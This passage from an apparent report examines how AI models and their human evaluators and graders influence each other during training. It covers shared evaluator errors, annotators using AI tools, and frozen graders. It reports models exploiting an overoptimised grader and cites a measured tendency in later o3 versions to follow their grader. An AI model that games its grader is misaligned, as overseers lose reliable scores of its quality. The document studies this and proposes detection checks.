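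There is some evidence that AI systems influence real people. Wei and colleagues cite work in which biased writing assistants changed users' later opinions on the topic. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues analysed chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking. A model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the influence came mainly from the person. These users are an extreme case, so their logs cannot be used to estimate s for ordinary evaluators.

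Evaluators who avoid AI may still be influenced by it through other people. *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) models people who respond to a platform's predictions, talk to one another, and then provide the data for its next predictions. It proves that nudging one person can shift the opinion of someone who ignores the platform, because the influence passes through that person's contacts. The effect grows as those contacts become more responsive to the platform.

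If the platform predicts everyone perfectly and everyone has the same number of contacts, the average opinion stays the same but differences between people shrink. In simulations based on the attitudes to smoking of 2,163 members of a social network, these differences almost disappeared after 30 rounds when people gave the platform's predictions a weight of about 0.9. A stable average is therefore poor evidence that evaluators still think independently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that groups of people and models may preserve more variety than groups of models alone.

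### Errors that evaluators share

Evaluators who never change their minds can still all make the same mistake. If people want a refusal rate of 20 but the evaluators misread their instructions and ask for 30, the models converge on 30 no matter how many evaluators there are.

Random errors can also overlap. Suppose each of M evaluators makes an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has a variance of Mσ² from the evaluators individually and M(M − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by M² gives the variance of their average:

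σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

For σ = 0.2, the typical error of the average is as follows.

| Evaluators, M | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 |

Evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 are never more accurate together than four independent evaluators, however many a developer hires. Splitting them between two pools whose errors are unrelated to each other would lower the floor on their combined error from 0.10 to 0.07.

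How long a shared error lasts also matters. If the error is new in every round, the models average the errors over time, and at h = 0.1 a typical error of 0.10 shrinks to 0.023. An error in the written guidelines does not shrink, and replacing the evaluators will not remove it if the new ones read the same guidelines.

### Annotators who use AI

Hired annotators may share errors because they use the same AI tools. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. That estimate is old, and choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so it is only a rough guide to preference labels today. Pohl and colleagues describe undisclosed AI responses as a threat to research on human behaviour, but do not measure how common these responses are.

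If models in the population supplied 40% of the labels that a developer counted as human, an anchor share of 10% would fall to 6%, and a drift of one point per round would produce a lasting error of about 16 points instead of 9. If the annotators used an older model that no longer changed, its labels would anchor the population at that model's position. Hiring more annotators with the same habits would not dilute that model's errors. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases across model families, which suggests that having annotators use different models might not help much either.

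### Frozen graders

A frozen grader doesn't change in response to others, so its s is 1. But it may not behave like an anchor on answers outside the range of its training data.

Suppose people prefer answers of about 300 words, but the labelled examples were all between 100 and 250 words. In that range, longer answers were better. A grader that learned to prefer longer answers would keep rewarding length beyond 300 words, and so push models away from the length people prefer.

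Picking the highest-scoring answers also favours answers that the grader overrated. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an unrelated grading error, both following bell curves. If quality and error have the same standard deviation, half of the gain in score from picking the highest-scoring answers comes from better quality. If training has made the answers so similar that the standard deviation of quality is only a third of that of the error, the share falls to 10%.

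Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested this in 2022, using a larger grader in place of human judgement. They trained a smaller grader on the larger one's labels, then optimised models against the smaller one. During optimisation, the larger grader's scores first rose and then fell. Højmark and colleagues measured a tendency in later versions of o3 to follow their grader, which could make this problem worse.

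Developers can refit a grader on fresh human labels of the models' current answers. The new labels cover answers that the original labels missed, but they also reflect any change in the labellers' views. Keeping the old grader for comparison would help show whether the new labels corrected a mistake or the labellers' views had shifted towards the models'.

### Testing whether an evaluator is still anchored

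The before-and-after design that Pohl and colleagues used can estimate s. Suppose an evaluator wants a refusal rate of 20%, works with a model that refuses 50% of requests, and afterwards wants a rate of 26%. The evaluator has moved 6 of the 30 points toward the model's rate, so s is 0.8. A control group is necessary because opinions may change for other reasons.

Randomly assigning evaluators to two models with different positions gives a cleaner comparison. If the models refuse 20% and 60% of requests, and their evaluators later ask for average rates of 28% and 36%, then 8 points of the 40-point difference have passed to the evaluators. Again s is 0.8, and any outside change that affects both groups equally cancels out. Detecting small effects requires many evaluators. If s is 0.9 and individual opinions vary by 20 points, a standard calculation gives about 400 per group. The test should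 also run for months, since a single session cannot reveal gradual changes.

An evaluator may agree with a model because the model is right, so agreement does not prove persuasion. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* tested models by introducing new independent evidence after the feedback loop and measuring the response. The same check would work for people. An evaluator who still responds properly to such evidence has not locked in.

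Detecting shared errors requires questions with known answers. A developer can mix these into evaluators' ordinary work and estimate ρ from how often pairs of evaluators make the same mistake. Having some annotators repeat a sample under supervision, without AI tools, would show how much the tools change their labels. A developer can check a frozen grader by collecting new human ratings of the models' latest answers every few rounds. If the grader's scores keep rising while those ratings stay flat or fall, the models are exploiting the grader.
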